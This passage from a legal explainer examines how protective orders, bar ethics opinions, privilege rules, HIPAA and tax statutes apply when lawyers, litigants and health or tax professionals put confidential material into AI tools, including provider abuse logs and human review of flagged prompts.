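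Litigants also put their opponents' documents into AI tools. Each side in a lawsuit may have to hand over trade secrets, personnel files or medical records, and a court can issue a protective order that restricts what the recipient does with them. According to ACEDS, such an order typically allows only the people it lists, such as lawyers, experts, court staff and support staff, to see the confidential papers.

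"Disclosure" therefore has a wider meaning under a protective order than under the adversary test. A litigant who attaches an opponent's contract to a prompt may breach the order even if the prompt keeps its work-product protection. In the computer-crime case, the lawyer's questions about the seized program are her own work, but her copy of the program came from the prosecution. If a court order limits who may see it, she needs to check that order before pasting the code into a model.

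Dorfman saw this problem in *Tate*. He made the company identify every produced document it had entered into ChatGPT, by Bates number (the page number that lawyers stamp on documents they exchange) where there was one. He left open whether the company had breached its protective order, and urged the parties to amend the order. The list itself helps the other side because, as Twigger observes, it reveals which documents the user thought important. Kelly and colleagues think it makes Tate's win much less valuable.

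In *Morgan*, the existing order did not mention AI, though Dominguez Braswell thought it arguably covered AI tools already. She gave Morgan ten days to name any platform he had used for V2X's confidential documents, and she rewrote the order for the future. A party may now put those documents into an AI tool only if the provider's contract:

- forbids the provider to store or use inputs to train or improve its model;
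- forbids it to disclose inputs to third parties, unless this is essential to delivering the service and the third party accepts equally protective duties;
- lets the user remove or delete the confidential information on request.

The user must also keep written proof of these terms. Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI, Protective Orders* (2026) calls the clause one of the first detailed provisions of its kind.

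It does not mention safety monitoring, and several common monitoring terms are hard to reconcile with it. The first condition can be read as banning storage for training or banning storage altogether. The narrower reading makes more sense, because the broader one would exclude nearly every service with a safety log. Even under the narrower reading, a provider that trains its safety models on flagged conversations would probably fail. The second condition is harder to meet. A provider can say that checking for misuse is essential to its service, and can justify using outside reviewers on that basis if they are bound by the same duties. Reporting a user to the police is much harder to describe as essential to delivering that user's answer. A provider also has difficulty with the third condition if it keeps flagged text for a fixed period regardless of what the customer asks.

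Morgan had proposed a clause that would have barred any platform whose terms allow training on uploads or "internal human-in-the-loop review". Dominguez Braswell found his draft vague and too weak in other respects. She found V2X's version better but over-engineered, apparently to fit the company's own contracts with AI providers. Her replacement does not prohibit a provider's employees from reading inputs. A firm could therefore comply while using a service whose staff may open flagged conversations, provided the contract meets the clause's other conditions.

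Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that the clause rules out most, if not all, free and cheap mainstream tools. Business accounts with suitable terms may require a company's purchasing department or cost more than an individual litigant can pay. To reduce the clause's burden, she let Morgan use any tool for material that V2X had not marked confidential and warned both sides against marking too much as confidential.

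### The ban on open tools in Jeffries

A Kansas court also restricted the use of AI tools with non-confidential documents. Paul, Weiss reports that in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, residents near a chemical facility alleged that toxic emissions had made them ill. The first protective order covered only confidential papers. It let the parties use secure, private AI tools, allowed training only for that lawsuit, and required deletion at the end. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Can 'Non-Confidential' Discovery Materials be Uploaded?* (2026) quotes the court as saying that in practice this meant using only "closed or secure AI Tools".

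The defendants then asked for similar limits on everything the parties exchanged. The plaintiffs objected that losing open tools would make the work more expensive. eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools for Reviewing Discovery Materials Denied by Court* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell sided with the defendants on 25 March. According to Baker Donelson, she reasoned that nobody can realistically claw back information once a provider has used it to train a model, that an upload might violate privacy law, and that the documents could affect the security of critical infrastructure. Mealey's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026) adds that the amended order requires a party to give written notice before using an AI tool on discovery materials.

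The concern about training matters little for a service that never trains on customers' text and deletes its safety logs after 30 days. The privacy concern can still apply, because uploading an exchanged document that contains a European employee's personal data may require a legal basis, however briefly the provider keeps the copy. The security concern also remains while a copy exists. A party choosing a tool under such an order should therefore check how the provider stores documents and who can access them, as well as whether it promises not to train on them.

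### An AI agent with access to a folder

In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided on 2 December 2026, Alan Tillman was defending a trademark suit without a lawyer. He kept his case papers, including everything that Airbnb had marked confidential, in a folder on his computer. Through his ChatGPT account, he gave Codex, an OpenAI agent that can open and work on local files, access to the folder. He believed the files never left his hard drive. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports his defence: "Nothing has been uploaded."

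The federal court in Kansas has a model clause on AI for protective orders, under which a party must "ensure" certain safeguards. Airbnb and Tillman had made it stricter. Their version required a party to certify in writing, before submitting confidential material to an AI tool, that it could delete the material from the tool at the end of the case, that no unauthorized person could see it, and that the environment was secure. Tillman had certified nothing, although he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report.

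Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. At an earlier hearing she had said she could not see it otherwise "under any read of the English language". Tillman proposed a definition based on whether the program intentionally selected, retrieved, indexed or reviewed a document, but she noted that his own conduct would still meet it.

Her reading also makes technical sense. An agent of this kind normally sends what it reads to a model on the provider's servers, where safety classifiers can score it like any other input. A user who gives an agent access to a folder may therefore expose hundreds of an opponent's documents to monitoring without pasting any text.

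A California magistrate judge had reached a comparable result in a trade-secret case in July. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes how a former employee and his new company violated a restraining order by continuing to run AI agents, some of which still had access to the old employer's information.

Tillman also could not have honestly given the required certificate. He told Airbnb that he could erase the folder and the results saved on his machine, but he could not confirm what the provider kept or backed up on its systems. His account had been at the Business level or higher throughout the federal case, so paying for a better plan had not solved the problem. The promise about unauthorised access is also hard for users of monitored services to make. A safety reviewer at the provider is unlikely to be on the list of people allowed to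 see Airbnb's papers, and a customer cannot know beforehand whether a reviewer will open a flagged conversation.

A careful litigant would find the clause in *Morgan* easier to satisfy, because it requires a contract that gives the user a right to deletion and written proof of that contract. Under the Kansas parties' clause, the user had to vouch for what would happen on servers the user did not control. An opponent who wants stronger assurance may prefer the Kansas wording, but few users could sign it without written confirmation from the provider that covers backups, safety logs and staff access.

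Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move the files to where his AI tools could not access them, with deadlines from 9 to 31 December. She also ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had written with its help. Either side could still ask the district judge to review her order.

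## Lawyers' duty of confidentiality, from e-mail to AI tools

A lawyer can face discipline for putting a client's information into the wrong tool, even after obeying every court order and losing no privilege. Lawyers learn which tools are acceptable mostly from ethics opinions, which are generally advisory. In them, committees of the American Bar Association (ABA) and of state and city bars explain how the conduct rules apply to given facts. Since the 1990s the committees have considered e-mail, online storage and AI models in turn, and most have allowed lawyers to use them with reasonable care. They have paid less attention to services whose staff may read the text.

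### E-mail and the provider's right to inspect it

The ABA's ethics committee approved lawyers' use of unencrypted e-mail in Formal Opinion 99-413 (1999). According to the Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Committee on Ethics* (2000), the committee read Rule 1.6 as requiring a channel in which the lawyer has a reasonable, though not absolute, expectation of privacy. It thought e-mail was no riskier than the channels lawyers already used, whose risks everyone accepted. Thieves steal letters, mail services often reserve the right to open packages, phone companies can monitor some calls, and a secretary may pick up a fax meant for someone else.

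The 1999 committee knew that administrators at internet companies could inspect messages. It accepted this because federal e-mail law allowed them to do so only when it was a necessary part of providing the service or protected the company's rights or property. An AI provider could describe much of its safety monitoring in similar terms. But that law probably does not cover consumer chatbots, so a lawyer who uses one has to look for comparable limits in the contract.

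Some state bars were stricter than the ABA committee, which asked for extra care only with highly sensitive information. As *ABA Formal Opinion 11-459* restates the committee's advice, a lawyer handling such information should consult the client and follow the client's instructions. Pennsylvania's bar wanted lawyers to get the client's consent to unencrypted e-mail, North Carolina's required a warning about interception, and Iowa's required either written consent or encryption for sensitive material.

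That later opinion, from 2011, also told lawyers to warn clients about channels that a third party may well be able to read, such as an employer's computer. The same reasoning suggests lawyers should now warn clients against pasting legal advice into a personal chatbot account.

### Mail that only a machine reads

The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 820* (2008) concluded that lawyers could use a free or cheap e-mail service for client messages even though the service's computers scanned them for keywords and displayed matching advertisements. A message about a trip, for example, might bring up an advertisement for a travel company.

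The committee relied on the provider's published policy, under which only the sender and the recipient read the messages. Scanning by computer therefore did not make anyone else more likely to learn their contents. The committee would have reached "the opposite conclusion" if people had reviewed the e-mails, or if the provider had reserved the right to disclose them to third parties without the sender's permission or a court order.

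A safety classifier that scores a prompt and discards it fits this reasoning well, but human review of flagged conversations does not, nor does a term that lets the provider report users to the police on its own initiative. A keyword match produced an advertisement, whereas a safety flag can lead an employee to open the conversation. The committee's approval did not cover a provider that used its scans for a purpose that put confidentiality at risk.

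Read literally, Opinion 820 would rule out most monitored AI services for New York lawyers. It might even rule out ordinary e-mail, since the ABA committee had accepted in 1999 that providers could inspect messages to protect their service. The New York committee was probably thinking of routine reading by staff rather than rare, logged inspections, but it did not draw that distinction. A lawyer who uses a service where people review flagged conversations therefore can't cite the opinion as approval.

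The committee also considered an old New York rule against using a client's secrets to benefit someone else without consent. It treated the provider's advertising income as incidental, like the profits of a litigation support company. Training a model on client prompts is harder to excuse this way, because the provider keeps a lasting benefit from what the client said.

### Online storage and the vendor's staff

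With online storage, the concern shifted from interception to the company that holds the files. In Opinion 842 (2010), the New York committee allowed lawyers to store client files online if they took reasonable care. Reasonable care could include checking that the provider had an enforceable duty of confidentiality and would tell the lawyer if it was served with a legal demand for the files. New Hampshire's ethics committee also allowed cloud computing, after weighing much the same factors as those listed in the comments to Rule 1.6.

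The ABA updated its e-mail advice in Formal Opinion 477R (2017). By then Rule 1.6 included a paragraph on reasonable efforts, and the committee told lawyers to apply the factors in the rule's comments case by case. Unencrypted e-mail remained acceptable for routine matters, but sensitive ones might need encryption or another channel.

Opinion 477R also recommended that lawyers investigate technology vendors, including their security policies, hiring practices, confidentiality agreements and systems for detecting conflicts of interest. Lawyers can ask an AI provider about most of these. Conflicts are difficult to check for, however, because a safety reviewer may not know whose case a prompt concerns before opening the prompt.

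### When a client must consent to AI

ABA Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies these ideas to generative AI. The committee was most concerned about "self-learning" tools, which use what people enter to improve later answers. Information from one client's case might appear in an answer to someone else, including a colleague at the same firm who should not see it. A lawyer must therefore get the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool. A lawyer who enters nothing about the case, for example when asking for a general list of contract clauses, does not need consent.

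For consent to be informed, the lawyer has to tell the client:

- why, in the lawyer's best judgment, the tool is worth using;
- how great the risk is, and what kinds of client information the tool will receive;
- how other people might use that information against the client;
- how the tool will help with the case.

The committee said that a general clause in an engagement letter is not enough. A client who reads only "we may use AI tools" learns none of these points. The defence lawyer in the computer-crime case would need to say that she wants to enter the client's account of the break-in and the seized program. She would also need to explain that software may flag the conversation, that the provider's staff may then read it, and how long the provider may keep it.

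A lawyer cannot say how likely human review is, because the large providers do not publish that figure, and she should probably tell her client this.

Detailed consent can also put privilege at risk. If the client has agreed in writing that strangers may read the conversation, an opponent who learned of the agreement could argue that the client never expected the conversation to stay private. The lawyer can reduce that risk by recording that the provider receives the text only to help her give legal advice, and that the client does not intend to waive privilege. Hiding the review from the client would be worse, because his consent would then not be informed.

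Under Opinion 512, even when consent is unnecessary, lawyers should read a tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who has, to learn who can access what they enter. The committee also borrowed from the cloud opinions in advising lawyers to find out whether the provider has an enforceable duty of confidentiality, will report security breaches and legal demands, and keeps information after the service ends.

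The committee did not specifically address abuse logs or safety reviewers. Its consent rule depends on whether a tool learns from prompts, so it does not automatically cover a service that never trains on prompts but lets employees read flagged ones. This is a weakness in the rule, because a client may reasonably care more about a stranger reading his whole confession than about its slight effect on a future model. A lawyer using such a service has to rely on the general duty to make reasonable efforts.

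In Opinion 388 (2024), the District of Columbia Bar tells lawyers to consider whether the provider, or anyone else outside the lawyer-client relationship, will be able to see what they enter into an AI tool.

### Illinois on abuse logs

The most direct advice on safety monitoring comes from the Illinois Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), which investigates and prosecutes misconduct by the state's lawyers. *The Illinois Attorney's Guide to Implementing AI* (ARDC, 2025) took effect on 1 October 2025. According to ARDC's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, the guide is a nonbinding companion to the Illinois Supreme Court's AI policy, which prevails if the two conflict.

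ARDC warns that a provider may keep logs to detect abuse, often for 30 days, even when the model itself stores no prompts under zero data retention (ZDR). These logs may contain what the user typed, and human moderators may read them. One example ARDC gives of the abuse they are meant to catch is generating malicious code, which is close to what the defence lawyer's prompts would look like to a classifier.

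Some providers let approved customers turn these logs off. The commission considers systems with the logs turned off generally more appropriate for sensitive information, because of the risk of storage and disclosure. The advice also shows that a lawyer should not rely on the term "zero data retention" alone, because some companies' versions do not cover the abuse logs.

The lawyer may not control these settings. If a firm buys a legal research product that sends prompts to another company's model, the product's maker chooses how long the model provider keeps the prompts. ARDC therefore recommends written assurances that cover both companies.

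ARDC's *GAI Terms of Use Checklist*, an appendix to the guide, would let a provider use customer data to deliver the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to develop or improve its services without explicit written consent. The checklist and the advice on logs suggest that lawyers can accept monitoring for much client work but should avoid stored logs for the most sensitive material.

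The guide sorts outside tools into public, consumer, business and enterprise categories, and ARDC tells lawyers to classify a tool by its safeguards rather than its marketing label. In its example, a tool that trains on prompts by default moves closer to the business category once the user opts out of training. But opting out may leave human review in place, as it does for personal ChatGPT accounts.

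ARDC's advice on client notice and consent depends on the tool and the information. For ordinary confidential information in a business-grade tool, it encourages lawyers to give clients notice and a right to opt out. For sensitive personal information, it encourages enterprise-grade safeguards, informed consent or both. This category includes passwords, so it could cover data that the seized program collected. For public and consumer tools, ARDC urges caution even with information that no longer identifies the client, and generally advises getting informed consent as well.

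ARDC says that a client's consent cannot replace the lawyer's own investigation of the tool. This is sensible, since few clients can judge a provider's retention terms, and a client facing prison may agree to almost anything his lawyer recommends.

### Other American guidance since 2025

Other bar bodies mostly ask general questions about access and contracts. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* 202505 tells lawyers not to use consumer-oriented AI tools where they cannot reasonably assure the protection of confidential information. For tools designed for legal practice, whether lawyers can give that assurance often depends on the vendor's contract. A vendor's promise of confidentiality is not enough, and lawyers must understand the terms and keep up with changes. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic decided to require storage for its newest models, so a firm that had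 checked its contract in May could have been wrong about those models a month later.

Alabama's state bar also treats a lawyer's ignorance of a tool as a professional failing. Its *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI creates no new duties and only puts existing ones in a new setting. According to Workplace Privacy Report, before entering client information, lawyers should know whether a platform keeps prompts, whether it may train on them and who can access them. The people with access would include safety reviewers.

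In an opinion of 22 December 2025, the New York City bar association considered AI tools that record, transcribe and summarise conversations between lawyers and clients. *Ethical ramifications of using AI in attorney-client conversations* (Diaz and Forbes, 2026) reports that the opinion emphasises notice and covers use by either the lawyer or the client. These tools expose more than a typed prompt does, because a lawyer can leave a name out of a prompt, but a transcription service receives everything the client says, including remarks unrelated to the case.

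An AI agent can also receive a client's confidences before any lawyer sees them. The Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-208, from February 2026, covers agents that talk to prospective clients on a firm's behalf. According to the NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the opinion allows firms to use such agents under certain conditions, including understanding how the tool works and protecting confidential information. Someone who writes to a defence firm might describe a crime in detail. If the firm's agent runs on a monitored model, the provider's classifier could flag the message before a lawyer at the firm reads it.

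California has also revised its advice to cover such agents. According to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*, the new guidance replaces a 2023 version and warns that agents can prepare court papers, review documents or handle intake without continuous prompting. Internet For Lawyers dates the update to May 2026 and notes that it warns against entering confidential information into insecure tools. *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (Dent, 2026) reports that the state bar has also proposed changes to the rules themselves.

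### Open and closed tools in Munir

British judges have used much stronger language about consumer chatbots. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which lawyers usually call *Munir*, three immigration judges in the Upper Tribunal dealt with two sets of representatives who had cited nonexistent cases. The tribunal made the decision in November 2025, but its citation is from 2026.

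The passage on confidentiality concerns the other case, not that of Fiza Munir, the applicant after whom the judgment is usually named. In that other case, an adviser, Tahir Mohammed, admitted that he had also put his e-mails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them, and had uploaded Home Office decision letters for it to summarise. He told the judges that he now realised this was a data breach and would inform the clients and his regulators.

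The judges said that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them on the internet in the public domain, which breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. They added that closed tools "such as Microsoft Copilot" could summarise documents without these risks. According to the decision's headnote, uploading confidential documents to an open tool might justify referring a lawyer to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and in any event calls for a referral to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator.

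Some of this is technically wrong. ChatGPT is not open source, which would mean that people may inspect and reuse its code. The Law Gazette suggests reading the phrase to mean public or consumer AI tools. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations are also not published on the internet, although OpenAI's staff may read them and the company may train on them. Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, a barrister's guide, that lawyers should read *Munir* differently once they understand what happens to an uploaded document.

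The passage also has limited legal weight. Nobody in the case had claimed privilege over the letters or asked to see them, so the judges did not have to decide whether privilege survived. The tribunal only made an observation, although later commentators often say it "held" that privilege was lost. The judges did not examine OpenAI's terms, logs or human review, or explain how a lawyer's unauthorised upload could waive a privilege that belongs to the client.

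People can still read prompts sent to a closed tool, as they do with some flagged prompts in Microsoft's Foundry service. The distinction in *Munir* therefore does not settle whether a business account is confidential enough when people may review flagged prompts.

Even so, other senior judges have taken the passage seriously. Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege* describes a speech in April 2026 by Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court. Citing *Munir*, he said that exchanges with public AI systems are unlikely to be privileged, because privilege requires confidentiality. An English lawyer who puts a client's letters into a personal ChatGPT account is taking a serious professional risk, even though the tribunal described the technology loosely.

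### Australia, Canada and South Africa

Australia has no ruling on AI and privilege, but its test for waiver makes human review relevant. Murray, Nolan and Pajaczkowska-Russell (2026) explain in *Contentious AI* that a court asks whether the client's conduct is inconsistent with the confidentiality that the privilege protects. Courts have accepted that general use of cloud storage does not by itself waive privilege. The three lawyers doubt that this reasoning fully covers an AI tool whose provider lets people read inputs for safety filtering or content moderation, since the user may be giving an unknown third party access.

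Murray and colleagues advise businesses to negotiate a contract that bars the provider's staff from reading prompts and answers, even for safety purposes, unless the law strictly requires it. This is stricter than the Illinois checklist, which allows the use of data to prevent abuse. Their term would protect clients better, but few small firms have the bargaining power to get it. Some providers, though, offer approved customers an arrangement without routine human review.

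Canadian law gives the client a stronger starting position. Canadian Lawyer's *AI, privilege and litigation strategy* (2026) describes solicitor-client privilege in Canada as quasi-constitutional, and Québec protects professional secrecy in its charter of rights. Canadian courts decided long ago that using e-mail does not end that secrecy, and they never presume waiver. A client who reasonably believed that an AI exchange was private could therefore argue that she did not give up such an important right by accepting a provider's standard terms. The article does not predict that this argument would succeed, because AI services process and keep the content and may reuse it.

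South Africa also lacks a definitive ruling. Jacklin-Levin (2026), in *Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege*, argues that a system should be closed legally and contractually as well as technically, meaning that the contract binds the provider to confidentiality, the provider does not train on inputs, and the organisation strictly controls its own access. This is a better test than the one in *Munir* because it does not rely on the product's name. But her definition does not specify whether the provider's safety staff may read a flagged prompt.

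### Four accounts for the same case

Under these authorities, the defence lawyer's practical questions are who can read what she enters, how likely they are to read it in this case, and whether she has a reasonable alternative. The answers depend on which of four kinds of account she uses.

The lawyer should not put the client's description of the break-in or the seized program into a personal chatbot account. If the service trains on prompts, Opinion 512 requires her to get the client's informed consent. Even if she turns training off, the provider's staff may read the conversation. The Washington opinion and the Illinois guide both suggest avoiding such tools for this material.

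Removing the client's name would not be enough if the code contains the name of the company whose network was attacked, because a reader could then find the news reports or the indictment. She can still ask a general question, such as how attackers usually move from one machine to another, as long as it includes nothing from the case.

**An enterprise account with review of flagged prompts.** Suppose the firm's contract forbids the provider to train on the firm's prompts, but allows it to keep them for 30 days and have a few approved employees read any that are flagged. Using this account is probably reasonable for most of the firm's work, if the firm gives the notice and opt-out that the Illinois commission encourages. Drafting a lease, for example, is unlikely to trigger a classifier, and little harm would follow if somebody read the draft.

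The defence lawyer's prompts are more sensitive than her colleague's and more likely to be flagged. Under the comments to Rule 1.6, the likelihood of disclosure and the sensitivity of the information both count, so the same account can be acceptable for her colleague and doubtful for her. She should use a service without human review if a suitable one is available. Otherwise she should get the client's specific consent and enter no more of his story than the technical question requires. If she only wants to know what the program can do, she may not need to include his confession.

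**A ZDR account** comes closest to the mail service in Opinion 820, because software checks the text and, ordinarily, nobody at the provider can read it later. If the provider does not train on prompts, Opinion 512 does not require consent on that ground. The Illinois guide would still favour telling the client. If the material includes passwords or other sensitive personal information, it would also favour using enterprise-grade safeguards, getting informed consent or both.

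She has to check what exceptions the ZDR agreement makes and whether the software she uses to access the model keeps its own copy. A lawyer whose evidence includes photographs of child abuse should not rely on ZDR for them, because OpenAI and AWS make an exception for such images.

If a law firm runs a model on its own hardware and the software sends nothing out, no AI provider can scan or read the prompts. Florida's bar advised in Opinion 24-1 (2024) that a lawyer does not need a client's informed consent under the confidentiality rule if using an AI program discloses nothing confidential to a third party. ABA Opinion 512 would still be relevant if the firm trained the model on its clients' files, because one client's information might then reach lawyers working for another client.

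Lawyers who host their own tools also take over work that a provider would otherwise do. ARDC says they become responsible for security, availability and legal compliance as well as confidentiality, and refers them to advice from the U.S. National Security Agency. A large firm may manage this well, but a two-person practice that forgets to install security updates could expose its clients' data to thieves. That may be a greater danger than a small chance of review by a provider's employee.

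## Rules that bind the provider itself to secrecy

American bar opinions place nearly all responsibility for secrecy on the lawyer, who has to read the provider's terms and judge whether they are good enough. US health law divides that responsibility between the hospital and the outside company. The hospital may give the company patient records only under a contract that limits what the company does with them, and the government can fine the company for exceeding those limits. In Germany, an employee of a lawyer's service provider who reveals a client's secret can go to prison.

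### When an AI provider becomes a business associate

The American rules come from HIPAA, a 1996 federal law on health information. They bind health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data, doctors and hospitals that bill electronically, and the "business associates" of all these organisations. eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions* defines a business associate as an outsider that creates, receives, maintains or transmits identifiable patient information for one of these organisations as part of a regulated function. An AI company whose model summarises a hospital's charts fits this definition, and so does a subcontractor that handles the information for it. If a clinic buys a start-up's note-writing tool that runs on OpenAI's API, both the start-up and OpenAI are business associates.

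The definition also names legal and accounting services, so a law firm that receives patient charts to defend a hospital in a malpractice suit is a business associate. If the firm puts those charts into a model, the AI provider becomes its subcontractor, and the firm needs a HIPAA contract with the provider in addition to whatever Rule 1.6 requires. A patient who describes her own symptoms to a personal chatbot gets none of this protection, because the provider is not working for a hospital or health plan.

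According to HHS, the US health department, a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key is still a business associate under HIPAA. The definition covers anyone who maintains the information, whether or not they can read it. Encryption stops strangers from reading a chart, but it doesn't stop malware from corrupting it or an outage from locking doctors out. The company need not report a theft of properly encrypted records if the thief did not also get the key, but it still has other HIPAA duties. By the same reasoning, an AI company cannot escape HIPAA by promising that only software will see the prompts.

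The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets out what the contract must contain. It has to list the permitted uses of the information and require the provider to:

- protect the information, and tell the customer about any use the contract does not allow;
- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions;
- open its records to HHS for inspection;
- return or destroy the information at the end, if feasible.

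The customer must also be able to end the contract over a serious violation. In its 2013 commentary, reprinted in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, HHS explained that each contract in the chain must be at least as strict as the one above it. If the clinic bars the start-up from letting people read prompts, the start-up cannot give OpenAI permission to do so.

### Safety review and the minimum-necessary rule

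As a rule, the contract may not let a business associate do anything with patient information that the hospital could not do. One exception covers uses that are necessary for the business associate's "proper management and administration". The contracts of OpenAI (2024) and Anthropic (2024) both included this exception. The regulation does not mention abuse monitoring, but a provider can argue that keeping criminals off its service is part of managing it. That argument is reasonable for automated scoring, but for human review the provider would also have to show that someone needed to read the text.

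Who employs the reviewer also matters, because HIPAA defines disclosure as giving information to someone outside the organisation that holds it. OpenAI is using the information internally when its own employee reads a flagged prompt, but if an outside contractor reads it, OpenAI has disclosed it and must bind the contractor to confidentiality.

Hospitals and business associates must make reasonable efforts to limit what they use or disclose to the minimum necessary for the purpose. HHS says the contract must also hold the business associate to the customer's minimum-necessary policies. If a poisons specialist asks a model how much of a common painkiller would kill a patient of a given weight, and a classifier flags the question, a reviewer could probably judge it without the patient's name, and perhaps without the rest of the chart. But the rest of the chart may prove that the question is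 medical. The provider can follow the rule by showing the reviewer one message first and opening more only if that message leaves real doubt.

OpenAI's 2024 contract deals with the rule oddly, by having the parties agree that all the patient information OpenAI receives is the minimum it needs. This agreement makes the hospital responsible for trimming its prompts, but it is a poor reason for letting an OpenAI employee read a whole conversation when one line would be enough.

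### What current AI health contracts allow

OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) requires API customers to have zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring before they send patient information. Both keep text out of the abuse logs. The only record OpenAI keeps from its automated screening is of which classifiers fired, when, how often and with what confidence. This record must not contain the customer's text or a summary of it, and OpenAI may keep the record indefinitely. Personal ChatGPT accounts and ChatGPT Business are not eligible for patient information.

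These terms protect patients well from curious readers, but they make mistakes harder to correct. The poisons specialist's hospital might build up a long record of alarming scores, and no reviewer could open the abuse logs to find out why. If OpenAI concludes that the scores show persistent or serious violations, it may suspend the account or end the HIPAA contract. The hospital may not put patient information in a support request, so it could defend itself only in general terms.

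Suspending a customer can itself create a HIPAA problem, because a cloud company may break the rules by blocking a customer's access to patient records, according to HHS. OpenAI reduces that risk by forbidding customers to keep their official patient records on its service and making them responsible for backups.

Anthropic treats its most capable models differently. *Before You Put PHI Into Claude* (Spencer, 2026) reports that HIPAA contracts signed before 2 December 2025 covered only Anthropic's API with zero data retention (ZDR). Customers with newer contracts can also use "HIPAA-ready" services that store text. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* describes these services as the usual way to use Fable with patient information. Hospitals therefore get no general exemption from the 30-day storage rule for these models. Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements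 (BAA) for Commercial Customers* allows a hospital to use them with ZDR only if the company has expressly authorised it.

HIPAA does not prohibit this storage, since a business associate may keep patient information if its contract allows it. The greater danger for a hospital is that staff will use the model through the wrong product. They can call Fable from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, without the HIPAA configuration and with ordinary storage. The model will answer, but the HIPAA contract will not cover what they typed.

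Spencer, who writes for a company that sells a competing product, reviewed the Anthropic contract and its implementation guide as they stood in August 2026. The documents let Anthropic use limited customer content, including patient information, for its trust and safety controls. They also make the customer promise that anything it submits in breach of the guide is not patient information. Spencer points out that this promise cannot change the legal status of a patient's chart. But a nurse who pasted a chart into the wrong field would put the hospital in breach of the contract, perhaps while it was trying to hold Anthropic to its duties.

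Even with ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, much as OpenAI does. The two companies differ mainly in how they treat the text itself. A patient who fears strangers reading their conversations would prefer OpenAI's API terms, while a hospital that fears wrongful suspension might want someone to be able to read the prompt and clear it.

### Psychotherapy and addiction treatment

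U.S. federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapy, although they generally recognise none between doctors and patients. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), a police officer had shot a man dead, and his family sued her and demanded notes of her counselling sessions with a licensed social worker. The Supreme Court held that the notes were privileged. It refused to let judges weigh a patient's privacy against the need for evidence case by case, because patients would not know in advance whether their words were protected. The same objection applies to any rule that would strip a therapist's prompt of privilege once a classifier flagged it and an employee opened it.

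The privilege protects confidential communications with a licensed psychotherapist, so a person who confides only in a chatbot has no claim under *Jaffee*. When a therapist uses a model to organise her notes, the conversation they record begins as privileged. Her HIPAA contract would help show that the conversation stayed confidential, although HIPAA compliance does not by itself settle whether the privilege applies.

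HIPAA also gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which are a mental health professional's notes on what was said in a session, kept apart from the rest of the patient's record. With a few exceptions, a therapist needs the patient's written authorisation to use or disclose them. One exception lets the therapist who wrote the notes use them for treatment, but it does not clearly cover sending them to an AI company, and no exception mentions a vendor's safety checks. A careful therapist would therefore get authorisation first. The definition excludes summaries of symptoms, diagnosis and progress, so a session summary that a model writes for the main chart gets only ordinary HIPAA protection.

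Another set of federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2, protects patients of federally assisted programmes that treat drug or alcohol problems. A programme may share records without the patient's consent with a "qualified service organisation", such as a data processor. That company traditionally had to agree in writing to be bound by the rules and, if necessary, to fight demands for the records in court. A 2024 amendment added HIPAA business associates to the definition, which makes it less clear whether they must still separately promise to fight such demands. OpenAI's 2024 healthcare contract did not contain that promise, so a clinic should ask for it. The promise is valuable when a provider stores flagged text, because the provider may be the first to receive a subpoena.

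### Tax advisers and return preparers

Under 26 U.S.C. 7525, tax advice from an accountant or other authorised tax practitioner is privileged to the same extent as if a lawyer had given it. The client can claim this privilege only in non-criminal tax matters before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), or in non-criminal federal tax cases to which the government is a party. It does not cover written promotion of tax shelters, and courts have refused to extend it to ordinary return preparation.

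The statute's privilege is based on the lawyer's, so the same disputes about monitoring apply to it. If an accountant puts a client's question into a consumer chatbot, the IRS can make the same argument that prosecutors made against Heppner. The statute would not protect the exchange in a criminal case, even if the service were perfectly private. A client who fears prosecution does better to hire a lawyer, who can then bring in the accountant under *Kovel*.

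A second statute, 26 U.S.C. 7216, makes it a crime for a tax return preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's information, or to use it for anything except preparing returns. The preparer faces up to a year in prison and ordinarily a fine of up to $1,000. A separate civil penalty is $250 for each violation, normally capped at $10,000 a year. The offence also covers people who provide services in connection with return preparation. This group almost certainly includes the maker of tax software with a built-in AI model, but it is less clear whether it includes a company that supplies a general-purpose model.

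Treasury regulations let a tax preparer send a client's information to certain helpers in the United States without the client's consent. The preparer may do this to have a return processed, but not to get another preparer's substantive judgment, such as whether the client may deduct a home office. AI models are good at such questions, so a cautious preparer would get consent before asking a model. The preparer also needs consent to send the information abroad.

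If the AI provider does count as a preparer, section 7216 complicates safety review. It restricts the use of tax return information as well as its disclosure, and the regulations have no exception as broad as HIPAA's for a company's own management. An employee who reads a flagged tax file to look for fraud is not helping to prepare the return. The preparer could address this by describing the review in the client's consent form.

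### Germany's rules for service providers

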